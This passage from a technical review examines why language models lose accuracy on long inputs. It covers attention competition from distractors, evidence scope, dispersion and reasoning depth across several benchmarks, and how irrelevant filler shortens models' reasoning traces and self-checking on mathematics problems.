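The formula predicts attention, and accuracy tracks attention only roughly. In this example, attention falls by 34 points with the first 1% of hard distractors, but Llama lost only 1.5 points of accuracy on Natural Questions. The researchers tried to sharpen the model's attention, which should have favoured the right passage, but accuracy fell, possibly because the model had not been trained with sharpened attention. The experiment therefore did not confirm that lost attention causes the errors.

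### Rival statements and attention

Liu tested a similar idea using sentences that contain four-digit codes, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." If competition for attention causes the failures, neutral text should cause few errors, similar statements should cause many, and the attention left on the correct sentence should predict errors better than input length does.

The measure of attention is the share that the sentence receives from the last token of the question:

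share = e<sup>*s*</sup> / (e<sup>*s*</sup> + sum of e<sup>*s<sub>j</sub>*</sup> over all other tokens)

Here *s* is the score of the correct sentence, treated as a single item for simplicity, and *s<sub>j</sub>* is the score of another token. Liu averaged this share over the eight attention heads that focused most on the sentence in a short input. Across five small models, the average was 51% to 77% in short inputs and 17% to 31% when other code statements filled the input.

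The results largely matched the predictions. Neutral text barely reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy, but when other code statements filled the same positions, the model was right only 11% to 21% of the time at lengths from 8K to 32K tokens. Attention predicted the drop in accuracy far better than length did, and adding the number of rival codes improved the prediction very little.

However, most of the harm came from statements that gave the river a different code. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens without a conflicting statement, the models were right 97% to 100% of the time, even when the text included codes for other things. With at least one conflicting statement, they were right 25% to 52% of the time. Every input of 4,096 tokens or more contained a conflicting statement, and those of 32K contained about 50 on average, so the test can't show how much harm codes for other things do in long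 inputs.

Nothing in the input marks one of the river's codes as correct, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. The table compares Qwen2.5-1.5B's losses at 2,048 tokens with those of a reader who gives every code for the river the same probability. The loss is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the correct code's probability in a short input to its probability in the longer one. With *n* rival codes, that reader's loss is ln(*n* + 1).

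| Rival codes | Measured loss | Loss from an even guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |
| 6 or more | 3.45 | at least 1.95 |

Having to guess could therefore account for about half of the measured loss. As with the rejected NoOp clauses, part of the apparent failure comes from questions with no single right answer.

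### What carries over to mathematics

A model also uses attention to find the premises of a mathematics problem, so text that draws attention away from them should reduce accuracy. Consistent with this, the models Zhang and colleagues tested often gave the answer to a different problem in the filler. Real files also contain contradictory numbers, for example when a company restates its revenue, but a good answer would point out the conflict.

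Neither Gao and colleagues nor Liu tested calculation, so it is unknown whether the first distractors added would also do most of the harm in a long mathematics problem. GSM-∞ comes close to testing this, because its filler resembles its premises, but its published scores do not show how accuracy changes as such filler gradually replaces neutral text.

Attention on the premises may also predict mathematical errors less well than it predicts failed lookups. The model that subtracted the small kiwis used all the necessary numbers but performed an extra operation, and a measure of attention on the correct premises could miss that error.

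### Length or competition?

Du and colleagues concluded that length alone hurts performance, while Liu concluded that length has little effect compared with the large effect of competing text. The two claims mostly concern different tasks, and Liu accepts that length may still harm reasoning. Du and colleagues did test mathematics, but the blank space and hidden tokens they used may themselves have hurt performance.

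Gao and colleagues' results give some support to both sides. With easy filler, Qwen3-Next-80B scored 88.5% on HotpotQA at 4K tokens and 90.0% at 128K, so the extra length did not lower its score. With only hard distractors, its score fell from 81.5% to 69.0%, but the longer input also contained many more distractors. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 86.5% to 70.0% even with easy filler.

In another experiment, the researchers started with 131K tokens, of which 20% were hard distractors, and removed only random passages. Accuracy rose even though all the hard distractors remained. Down to 47K tokens, the gain was about the same as when they removed hard distractors from an input that started with 80% hard distractors. This suggests that length itself affects accuracy, unless the random passages were also competing for attention.

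Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying the amount of neutral text and the number of distractors independently in the same word problems. The neutral text should be varied prose without numbers, since blank space and repeated sentences are unusual inputs. People should check that a careful reader can rule out every distractor, and each input should end with one clearly marked question.

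| Comparison | If only competition matters | If only length matters |
|---|---|---|
| No distractors, 4K to 128K tokens | no change | accuracy falls |
| 20 distractors, 4K to 128K tokens | no change | accuracy falls |
| 128K tokens, 0 to 200 distractors | accuracy falls | no change |

If accuracy fell with length only when the 20 distractors were present, length would be making the distractors more harmful. About 700 problems per condition would usually be enough to detect a fall from 90% to 85%. Extra text can also move the premises away from the question, so one version should put all the extra text before the problem to keep those distances the same.

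Each input should also come with a lookup question, such as how many friends bought clips from Natalia in April, asked in a separate run. If neutral text lowered accuracy on the calculation but not on the lookup, Du and colleagues would be right about reasoning and Liu would be right about retrieval.

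## How many premises, how far apart, and how many steps

Even if the input's length and filler stay the same, a problem can become harder because it needs more premises, the premises are further apart, or the solution takes more steps. A model can miss any premise, and Natalia's problem has two while Mrs. Lim's milk problem has five.

The simplest calculation assumes that a model finds each premise with the same probability *p*, and that finding one has no bearing on finding another. The chance of finding all *n* premises is then *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* = 0.97, a model finds one premise 97% of the time, all of five 86% of the time, and all of ten 74% of the time. If each of *m* steps is also correct with probability *q*, then

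chance of a correct answer = *p*<sup>*n*</sup> × *q*<sup>*m*</sup>

For Mrs. Lim's five numbers and five operations, *p* = 0.97 and *q* = 0.99 give 82%.

However, premises are rarely independent. For example, the two temperatures in MATHHAY's question about global warming are in one sentence. One premise can also point to another, as "half as many clips in May" refers back to April. Misses may also cluster in a few difficult inputs, such as those with many distractors. If a model found every premise in 97% of inputs and none in the rest, it would find all ten 97% of the time.

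Dependence can also lower the chance of finding all ten premises. Whitecross and Rahimi found that models copy less reliably after reasoning, so a model may be more likely to miss premises it looks up late in a solution. But if *p* averages 0.97, the ten miss rates add up to 30%, so at most 30% of inputs can have a missed premise, and the chance of finding all ten is at least 70%. A score for finding single premises therefore gives only a range for finding all ten, in this case 70% to 97%.

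### Does attention shrink in proportion to length?

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, propose a much steeper decline. They start from the assumption that a model spreads its attention evenly over the input. If the needed text has *s* tokens and the whole input has *L*, then

share of attention on the needed text = *s* / *L*

If the answer requires *k* successful selections of evidence, they estimate that

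chance of success ∝ (*s* / *L*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Doubling the input would halve the chance of success for a question with one fact and quarter it for a question with two.

They tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 200 questions each from SQuAD, where a question needs a single passage, and HotpotQA, where it connects facts from different passages. They kept up to 256 tokens around the answer and added unrelated passages in front until the input reached 2,048 tokens. The table compares the formula's predictions with GPT-4.1's results and with GPT-4o's results on MATHHAY.

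| Questions | Change in length | *k* | Starting accuracy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 256 to 2,048 | 1 | 63.5% | 7.9% | 57.0% |
| HotpotQA | 256 to 2,048 | 2 | 57.5% | 0.9% | 30.5% |
| MATHHAY | 32K to 128K | 1 | 54.4% | 13.6% | 50.4% |

The formula correctly predicts larger losses for questions with more facts, but it greatly overestimates their size. GPT-4o lost only 4 points when the input became four times as long. To match GPT-4.1's measured losses, *k* would have to be about 0.05 for SQuAD and 0.3 for HotpotQA.

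Even the comparison between the two question sets is uncertain. The researchers chose the 256 tokens to include the answer, but they may have left out the other fact a HotpotQA question needs. GPT-4.1 got 42.5% of these questions wrong before the researchers added any text.

The main fault is assuming that all tokens receive equal attention. In the formula from Gao and colleagues, a correct passage that scores 8.5 above easy filler gets 95% of the attention among 250 filler passages and still 83% among 1,000. Accuracy also doesn't change linearly with attention, as Liu's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B showed.

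### Measuring scope, dispersion and depth

A better account needs separate measures of how much evidence a question requires, how far apart that evidence is, and how many steps follow. Qin, Barker and colleagues define all three in *Beyond Context Length* (2026) for LURCH, a benchmark they published that October. They define evidence as the passages that support the answer. *L* is the length of the input in tokens, *S* is the total length of the evidence, and *H* is the distance from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last.

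- **Evidence scope** = *S* / *L*, the share of the input that the evidence takes up.
- **Evidence dispersion** = (*H* − *S*) / (*L* − *S*), the share of all other text that is between the first and last pieces of evidence.
- **Reasoning depth** is the number of steps in the longest chain where each step depends on the one before. Looking up a fact counts as a step.

Suppose an input of 100,000 tokens contains three evidence passages of 200 tokens each, starting at tokens 10,000, 50,000 and 90,000. The evidence totals 600 tokens, so its scope is 0.6%. The span from the start of the first passage to the end of the last is 80,200 tokens, of which 79,600 are other text. The input has 99,400 tokens of other text in total, so the dispersion is 79,600 / 99,400 = 0.80. If the three passages were adjacent, the scope would still be 0.6%, but the dispersion would be 0.

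Of the passages, only the outermost two affect dispersion, so moving the middle one next to the first would leave dispersion at 0.80. Scope and dispersion also depend on the input's length. Adding another 100,000 tokens of filler at the end would halve scope to 0.3% and dispersion to 0.40, although the evidence and its spacing would be unchanged.

Natalia's problem has a depth of three. The solver can look up both premises independently, so both lookups are at depth one. Halving 48 is at depth two, and adding the two months is at depth three. The operation count in GSM-∞ differs from depth because it leaves out lookups and counts steps separately even when the solver could do them in parallel.

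Depth is a poor measure of how much work a counting question takes, because LURCH treats adding or counting any number of items as one step. Adding a hundred sales figures from a hundred pages has a depth of two, the same as comparing the release years of two films.

### Small effects in LURCH

Qin and colleagues started with 323,040 questions from 26 sources and kept 6,550 questions from 17 of those sources, with inputs of 32K to 256K tokens. They dropped questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer without the documents, as well as artificial texts. The typical input has 103K tokens, and the evidence usually takes up less than 1% of it. Only 11% of the questions have all their evidence in one block, and 65% need at least two dependent steps.

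Only some of the questions are mathematical. Nearly half come from DocFinQA, SciTrek and CorpusQA, which mostly ask for calculations, counts or comparisons of numbers. Many of the others are about Wikipedia articles, novels, past conversations or bugs in code.

The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B three times on every question. They then used a regression to estimate how each property relates to the score when the others stay the same:

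expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

*z* = task + model + *b*<sub>1</sub> length + *b*<sub>2</sub> scope + *b*<sub>3</sub> dispersion + *b*<sub>4</sub> depth

The first two terms account for differences in task difficulty and model strength. The other four predictors are on a logarithmic scale. The table shows the predicted change in score, in percentage points, when a property rises from the 25th to the 75th percentile for its task.

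| Property | All 17 tasks | Nine tasks where depth varies enough |
|---|---|---|
| Input length | −1.7 | −2.1 |
| Evidence scope | −2.1 | −2.7 |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.6 | −3.0 |

All these effects are statistically reliable across the 17 tasks, but they are small. A drop of two points means two more wrong answers in a hundred, and adding the three new properties to a regression that already included the task, model and length reduced its prediction error by only 0.58%. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the three properties as strongly correlated with performance.

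The effects are small partly because the regression compares questions within the same task, whereas GPT-4o's 37-point gap on MATHHAY was between different types of question. The four newer models also averaged about 85% on LURCH, which leaves less room for large differences. And the effects vary by model. Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly better on questions with a wider scope.

Longer inputs lowered scores more when the evidence was spread out. Going from a short to a long input for the same task lowered the predicted score by 2.0 points at high dispersion and 1.1 points at low dispersion. Qin and colleagues call the first a sharp decline and the second relatively stable, which is strong wording for a 0.9-point difference. Longer inputs also seemed to lower scores more at greater depth, but that difference could be due to chance.

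Difficulties also added up. The next table compares scores with the average for the same task and model. "High" means above the task's median, and "extreme" means in its top tenth.

| Scope, dispersion and depth | Questions | Difference from average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None high | 2,212 | +2.2 |
| One high, and extreme | 345 | −2.8 |
| All three high, none extreme | 164 | −5.4 |
| All three high, at least one extreme | 193 | −7.0 |

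The researchers conclude that moderately high values on all three properties are worse than an extreme value on one, but the margins of error for the two groups overlap considerably, so the order is uncertain. The regression, which adds the effects within *z*, predicted a score of 77.7% on the 164 questions with three moderately high values. The models scored 76.1%, so there is no clear sign that the combination does extra harm.

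SciTrek may be an exception. When its evidence was widely dispersed, scores were 12.6 points lower on the deepest questions than on the shallowest, but there was almost no gap when the evidence was close together. Across the other tasks, the gap at high dispersion was only 0.8 points. Since SciTrek asks models to count and compare details across many articles, its pattern may matter more for mathematics than the averages do.

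These are associations, and deeper questions may also be harder for other reasons, such as vaguer wording. The depth measure is also imprecise. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra each mapped the reasoning for every question, and they agreed on the depth for 65.6% of them. Random errors in a measure usually make its effect look smaller, so depth may matter more than the regression shows.

The selection of questions could also hide some of the effect. For sources without marked evidence, the researchers kept a question only if Gemini 3.7 Flash answered it correctly from the selected passages in all three attempts. This filter removes many questions that are hard to reason through even with all the facts.

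### Puzzles that set each factor separately

Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025), in *CogniLoad*, controlled similar factors by generating logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes several people, then gives a series of statements that change their clothes, location or other details. In one puzzle, Brent starts with green socks and purple gloves and last listened to classical music. The first two statements make these changes:

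1. Everyone in green socks switches to electronic music.
2. Anyone with purple gloves whose last music was classical changes to yellow gloves.

The second statement doesn't apply to Brent, because the first has changed his music to electronic. A reader who missed the first would wrongly give him yellow gloves. The statements don't name anyone, so the solver can't find the relevant ones by searching for "Brent".

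Each puzzle has 20 to 250 statements, and 5% to 95% of those statements affect the person in the question. A difficulty level from 1 to 10 controls the number of people and details and how complicated the statements can be. In total, 22 models were tested on up to 14,000 puzzles each. The table shows average accuracy for three models by number of statements.

| Model | 20 statements | 50 statements | 250 statements |
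|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 98% | 76% |
| o3 | 99% | 98% | 68% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89% | 66% | below 50% |

Only GPT-5 and o3 scored above 50% with 250 statements. In the researchers' regression, GPT-5's odds of a correct answer fell by a factor of about 4.7 each time the number of statements doubled, but by a factor of only about 1.5 each time the difficulty rose by one level.

Longer puzzles contain more steps as well as more text. If half the statements are relevant, going from 50 to 250 statements raises the number of relevant ones from 25 to 125. A 250-statement puzzle in which 10% are relevant also has 25 relevant statements, so comparing it with the 50-statement puzzle would show the effect of adding irrelevant statements. The published averages combine puzzles with different shares of relevant statements, so they don't isolate this effect.

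Most models did worst when 25% to 50% of the statements were relevant. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97% with the fewest relevant statements to 89%, then rose to 91% with the most. A higher share of relevant statements means more changes to track but fewer distractors to reject, and Kaiser and colleagues attribute the U shape to these opposing effects.

Length and difficulty together hurt 17 of the 22 models more than their separate effects would predict. GPT-5 and o3 showed no such interaction, but these two models solved only a tenth as many puzzles as most of the open models, so a small interaction would be harder to detect.

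Apart from exceeding the token limit, the most common error was tracking the changes incorrectly. The limit was 32K tokens for input and output combined. Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded it on 268 of 350 puzzles with 250 statements, and GPT-5 exceeded it on 32. Gemini's low score on long puzzles is therefore weak evidence of whether it could have solved them with a higher limit.

### Scattered decoys and the size of the search

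*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* varies the spread of the distractors instead of the premises. The model receives a list of about 26,000 random words and must find five consecutive words in alphabetical order. The researchers add eight decoys, each with two neighbouring words swapped, and either scatter them through the list or put them near the correct sequence.

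| Model, high reasoning effort | No decoys | Decoys scattered | Decoys together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 97% | 1% | 98% |
| GPT 5.4 | 62% | 0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 2% | 64% |

Decoys had a drastic effect only when the researchers scattered them. The premises are the same whether the decoys are scattered or clustered, so neither the number of premises nor their spread can explain the difference. All three models scored higher with clustered decoys than with none, so the cluster may help by marking the part of the list that the model should check.

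The effect of scattered decoys was much weaker in lists of words from real documents. Opus 4.6 fell from 61% to 49%, GPT 5.4 stayed at 36%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 6% to 11%. The near-total failure on random words may therefore not carry over to ordinary text.

Another experiment shows that token count can be a poor measure of how much a model has to search. When the researchers used shorter words to fit 60,000 words into the same 128K tokens, GPT 5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%. A table of short numbers may also contain many more items to check than prose of the same length.

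Asking for the longest alphabetical sequence, instead of any sequence of five, also lowered Opus 4.6's score from 97% to 23%. To be sure of the longest sequence, a model has to check the whole list and remember the longest one found so far. Finding a maximum or a total also requires going through the whole list and keeping a running result.

Some of these failures come from the limit on the models' output, which was 16K tokens in most tests. Increasing the limit to 128K raised GPT 5.4's score without decoys from 62% to 92%. A higher limit also helped with the harder versions, but the model still scored lower on all of them than on the basic task.

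### Newer models on GraphWalks

GraphWalks, which Arjmandi used, gives the model a long list of links between nodes. Its two tasks separate finding scattered facts from following dependent steps. In the parents task, the model lists every node that links directly to a given node. Those links may be anywhere in the input, but the model can find them in a single pass. In the breadth-first search task, the model starts from one node and follows links for several steps, each of which depends on the nodes found in the previous step.

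Agentpedia quotes results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, a model released in June 2026. On breadth-first search, Mythos 5 scored an F1 of 91.1 out of 100 at 256K tokens and 79.4 at 1M, while Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1 at the same lengths. On the parents task at 1M, Mythos 5 scored 97.5.

The 18-point gap between Mythos 5's two scores at 1M suggests that several dependent steps are harder for it than finding scattered links. The tasks may also require the model to return lists of different sizes, which could account for some of the gap. Neither task requires arithmetic.

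These scores are clearly higher than those of models from a few months earlier. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k*, a public results page, lists 61.5% for Opus 4.6 and 45.4% for GPT-5.5 on breadth-first search over more than 128K tokens. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scored 80.0%. These figures come from tests with different input lengths and settings, so small gaps between them are not reliable.

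Developers have since emphasized other tests more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports only a retrieval test, MRCR, in its long-context table. The model has to return the right one of eight similar items from a long conversation, which, like the needle test, requires no calculation. At lengths from 512K to 1M tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists a single long-context test, ProgramBench.

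### Training on retrieval, synthesis and reasoning

If a long-input problem requires finding facts, combining them and reasoning with them, training on all three should help. In June 2026, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Engineering*, tested this with 14,069 training examples of up to 64K tokens:

- Retrieval examples hide facts under different wording. A passage might state that Alice loves the texture of salmon, and the question asks who enjoys eating fish.
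- Synthesis examples combine facts from several documents. One asks which of several basketball players was youngest when he won his first championship, so the model must work out each player's age and compare them all.
- Reasoning examples are difficult mathematics problems. A language model rewrote each as a story in at least five fragments, and the researchers scattered these through an unrelated document.

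They trained three Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning, with a reward based only on the final answer. The table shows scores before and after training.

| Model | Average of seven tests | LongReason | DocFinQA | GraphWalks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 53.4 → 60.6 | 69.5 → 82.1 | 39.8 → 48.4 | 48.7 → 49.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.9 → 53.1 | 68.3 → 73.9 | 38.8 → 39.6 | 42.3 → 41.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 61.8 → 68.2 | 81.6 → 84.9 | 41.1 → 51.6 | 66.0 → 67.8 |

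The mathematics examples follow LongReason's method of splitting a short question into scattered passages, which may explain part of the gain on LongReason. DocFinQA is better evidence because it requires calculations from real financial reports. Two of the three models gained about 9 and 11 points on it. GraphWalks scores hardly changed, so the training did little to improve performance on long chains of dependent searches.

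Xu and colleagues also trained the 4B model for 50 steps on different parts of the mixture. Its average rose from 53.4 to 55.8 with retrieval alone, 56.4 with synthesis alone and 56.9 with reasoning alone. It rose to 57.6 with the full mixture and 57.5 with only retrieval and reasoning.

A difference of 0.1 points is too small to establish the researchers' conclusion that all three kinds of task are necessary for the best result. Synthesis and reasoning together scored 56.0, below either one alone, which suggests that differences of a point may be due to chance. The scattered mathematics problems were at least as useful as any other kind of example, although they made up less than a fifth of the full mixture.

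The benefits extended beyond the lengths used in training but shrank. On LongBench v2, the 4B model gained 8.6 points on inputs up to 64K tokens, 6.9 on those from 64K to 256K, and 2.1 on those above 512K. The main results don't include the same questions with only the necessary text, so the training may have improved the models' general reasoning as well as their reasoning over long inputs.

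## How long inputs shorten the model's own reasoning

Reasoning models write a long trace before they answer, and they spend much of it checking an answer they have already found. The traces become shorter when irrelevant text precedes a problem. A model that checks less could lose accuracy even when it has every premise, so shorter traces are one possible reason for losses like those Du and colleagues found with hidden filler.

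### Olympiad problems after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare

In *Reasoning Shift*, from April 2026, Gleb Rodionov of the technology company Yandex tested five models on the 400 olympiad problems in IMOAnswerBench. Each model attempted the problems both on their own and after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays. The prompt labelled the plays as old data, marked where they ended, and then gave the instructions and the complete problem. The models therefore didn't have to search for premises or work out which question to answer.

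| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after filler | Trace, problem alone (tokens) | Trace, after filler (tokens) | Change in trace length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 | −51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 | −32% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 | −21% |
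| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 | −14% |

Models whose traces shrank more always lost more accuracy. This fits the idea that shorter reasoning causes the loss, but there are only five models, and the filler could cause both changes separately. Gemini's loss of 2.5 points amounts to ten problems and could be chance. The limit of 80,000 reasoning tokens can't explain the short traces, because the models rarely reached it.

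The paper's text reports larger drops, including 15% for Gemini. These match the results of another condition, in which the models had to solve two problems in one reply and Gemini's accuracy fell to 67.0%. That condition doubles the work, so it is a poorer test of the effect of irrelevant text. In a separate condition, where the models had solved an unrelated problem earlier in the conversation, Gemini scored 82.5%, almost the same as with the problem alone, and Kimi's reasoning traces grew slightly longer.

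Rodionov also tried mathematical filler, made of lemmas from olympiad mathematics (intermediate results used to prove larger ones) and their proofs. With this filler, gpt-oss-120b solved 63.5% of the problems using 11,055 tokens, and Qwen3.5-27B solved 68.0% using 15,465. Both results are close to those with Shakespeare's plays, so the plays' unrelated subject matter is not the cause.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 easier competition problems, even a few hundred tokens of filler shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning traces by 18%, and longer filler shortened them by about half.

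Filler that resembles the question can instead lengthen the model's reasoning. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distracting text to questions from 11 test sets. Reasoning traces became slightly shorter as the added text grew longer, but as the text grew more similar to the question, traces became longer and accuracy fell. The models apparently used the extra tokens to work out whether the similar text mattered, so a long trace does not guarantee careful reasoning about the problem itself.

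Unrelated text also lowered scores in that study. On the 2025 AIME, an American competition, adding an unrelated document reduced gpt-oss-120b's score from 93.0% to 86.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 87.7% to 81.3%. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so each drop equals about two problems.

### Less checking after the first answer

To find out which part of the trace was missing, Rodionov located the first candidate answer, which is the first possible solution a model states. The table gives the average number of tokens before and after that answer on MATH-500.

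| Model | Before first answer, problem alone | Before first answer, with filler | After first answer, problem alone | After first answer, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 797 | 698 | 2,624 | 1,677 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 574 | 516 | 4,115 | 2,029 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 656 | 638 | 1,273 | 589 |

At least 90% of the shortening came after the first answer. With filler, the models took about as long to reach a solution but spent much less time reviewing it. In Qwen3-32B's traces, a sentence stating the final answer was the last one 57% of the time without filler and 68% with it.

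Qwen3-32B's traces contain no sign that the plays confused the model. They seldom mention the plays, and only to dismiss them. One trace raises the possibility that the problem came from *Coriolanus*, then concludes that the mathematics is a separate task.

To test whether filler makes a model stop, Rodionov took traces that Qwen3-32B had written with filler, cut off the last 50 tokens of each, and had the model write the ending again with different amounts of filler before the problem and the unfinished trace. This kept the problem and the preceding reasoning the same, whereas complete traces also differ in what they say. The table shows how many of the new endings finished the trace and how many contained words that often introduce a check.

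| Filler | Trace ended | "Wait" | "Alternatively" | "But" | "Maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 17% | 46% | 23% |
| 128 tokens | 26% | 10% | 11% | 38% | 17% |
| 16,000 tokens | 46% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 9% |

In one problem, the model found that 196 has nine divisors and confirmed it. It then proposed another check when the input had no filler, but wrote down its final answer when the input had 16,000 tokens of filler.

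This is good evidence of cause and effect in Qwen3-32B, but the result does not hold for every model. In the same kind of experiment, filler raised the share of finished traces from 3.1% to 11.0% for Qwen3.5-27B and left it at 16.1% for Gemma 4 31B. Gemma's traces on MATH-500 had shrunk by more than a third, so something before the last few sentences must have shortened them.

Filler also raised the model's stated confidence. Rodionov inserted a request into the nearly finished traces, asking the model to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". For traces that Qwen3-32B had written with filler, it gave the top rating to 41.2% when no filler preceded them and to 85.4% of the same traces when 16,000 tokens of filler did.

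The size of this increase depends on the wording. When the model had to give a number from 0 to 99, the share of top scores rose only from 82.1% to 90.2%. The model also became overconfident before it had finished a solution. Halfway through a trace, the share of top ratings rose from 16.8% to 36.8%. A model that is surer of its answer has less reason to check it, but the experiment does not show that the confidence caused the traces to end.

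### When less checking costs accuracy

Accuracy can stay nearly the same when the reasoning trace gets shorter. With filler in the input, Qwen3-32B's traces on MATH-500 were about 30% shorter, but its score fell only from 96.5% to 95.0%. On a set of programming problems, gpt-oss-120b wrote a third less and its score fell from 89% to 88%. Accuracy fell more on harder problems. On easy problems, the model's first answer is usually right, so checking it rarely changes the result.

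Researchers have also removed checks on purpose. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) made 50 hesitation words, such as "wait" and "but", less likely to appear in the traces of models compressed to use less memory. The traces became 12% to 23% shorter on average, and accuracy mostly held or improved. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports minimal accuracy losses from a similar method at every difficulty level of MATH-500.

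Further checking can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Lotfi and colleagues found that a small uncompressed model got 72 MATH-500 problems wrong, and in 19 of those it had reached the correct answer but didn't give it as its final answer. Severe compression raised that number to 139.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how much checking improves accuracy on harder problems. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, including two years of the AIME. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. More than 90% of the checks left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer.

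By that measure, reduced checking could explain only part of the losses on olympiad problems. A model that stopped checking altogether would lose 3.5 points, which is about half of Qwen3.5-27B's 6.7-point loss and a third of gpt-oss-120b's 9.8-point loss.

The estimate is rough because Kang and colleagues' average includes easy problems, and checking may help these two models more than that average suggests. The paper's figures also leave out the checks a model makes before its first answer. Models take longer to reach that answer on harder problems, so the olympiad traces may have lost text from this stage that the MATH-500 traces never contained. gpt-oss-120b wrote 12,000 fewer tokens per olympiad problem, which is several times the length of an entire MATH-500 trace from the models in the table above.

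### Remedies as tests of the cause

If short traces cause the loss, making a model write more should restore its accuracy. Rodionov tried this on the olympiad problems with two kinds of prompt.

One prompt was an instruction at the start to use the greatest possible effort, write out every step and test the logic against alternatives. The other was the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again," added to the end of a trace that the model had already written with filler in its input. The model then continued the trace with the filler either kept or removed.

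| Condition | Gemma 4 31B, accuracy | Gemma 4 31B, tokens | Qwen3.5-27B, accuracy | Qwen3.5-27B, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler, ordinary prompt | 67.0% | 6,252 | 67.8% | 16,415 |
| Filler, request for more effort | 70.9% | 7,198 | 70.5% | 15,960 |
| Forced re-check, filler kept | 68.3% | 8,058 | 68.5% | 18,191 |
| Forced re-check, filler removed | 71.8% | 10,301 | 69.3% | 19,865 |
| Problem alone, ordinary prompt | 72.7% | 9,240 | 74.5% | 28,771 |

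The request for effort improved both scores, but Qwen's traces became slightly shorter, so longer reasoning can't explain its gain. With the same request, gpt-oss-120b wrote 14% more, but its accuracy fell from 64.0% to 61.8%. Its traces were still 51% shorter than those it wrote with the same request and no filler.

The forced re-check is a more controlled comparison because each pair of results starts from the same traces. With the filler kept, the re-check recovered 1.3 of the 5.7 points that Gemma had lost and 0.7 of Qwen's 6.7. With the filler removed, it recovered 4.8 points for Gemma and 1.5 for Qwen. Both models also wrote more without the filler. For Gemma, filler seems to have made the checks less effective as well as less frequent. For Qwen, the difference between re-checking with and without filler is only about three problems.

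Qwen was still 5.2 points short after checking its work without any filler. It may have kept relying on mistakes in the trace it was continuing. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested this kind of reliance by giving Qwen3-14B a reasoning trace that conflicted with the evidence provided, on questions that connect several facts. The model's answer followed the old trace in 72.2% of cases, and in 73.6% when it was told to check the trace against the evidence. When it reasoned from scratch, it followed the trace in 4.4% of cases and the evidence in 86.6%.

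Those questions required no mathematics, but reasoning models also correct few of their own errors on mathematics problems. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering repaired only five wrong answers, and all five repairs were to the format. Some of the accuracy Qwen lost with filler could therefore have come from errors it made before it began checking, which later checks rarely correct.

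Rodionov also tried to remove this shortening through further training of Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT, an open model at an early stage of its reasoning training. He used a tenth of the model's original training examples, leaving a quarter of these unchanged and putting up to 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare or unrelated conversation in front of each of the others. The table shows the model's results on MATH-500.

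| Text before the problem | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Trace before training (tokens) | Trace after training (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 96.1% | 2,671 | 2,869 |
| 16K of conversation | 92.2% | 94.5% | 1,781 | 2,674 |
| 32K of conversation | 89.1% | 89.8% | 1,611 | 2,606 |
| 32K of Shakespeare | 91.4% | 93.8% | 1,908 | 2,806 |

Training almost eliminated the shortening, even with twice as much filler as the model had trained on. Traces after Shakespeare went from 71% to 98% of their length without filler. But the accuracy loss with Shakespeare as filler shrank only from 3.1 to 2.3 points, and the loss with 32K of conversation grew from 5.4 to 6.3. Each point is only five problems, so these changes could be chance. After training, the model was still less accurate with filler than without it, even though its traces were about the normal length.

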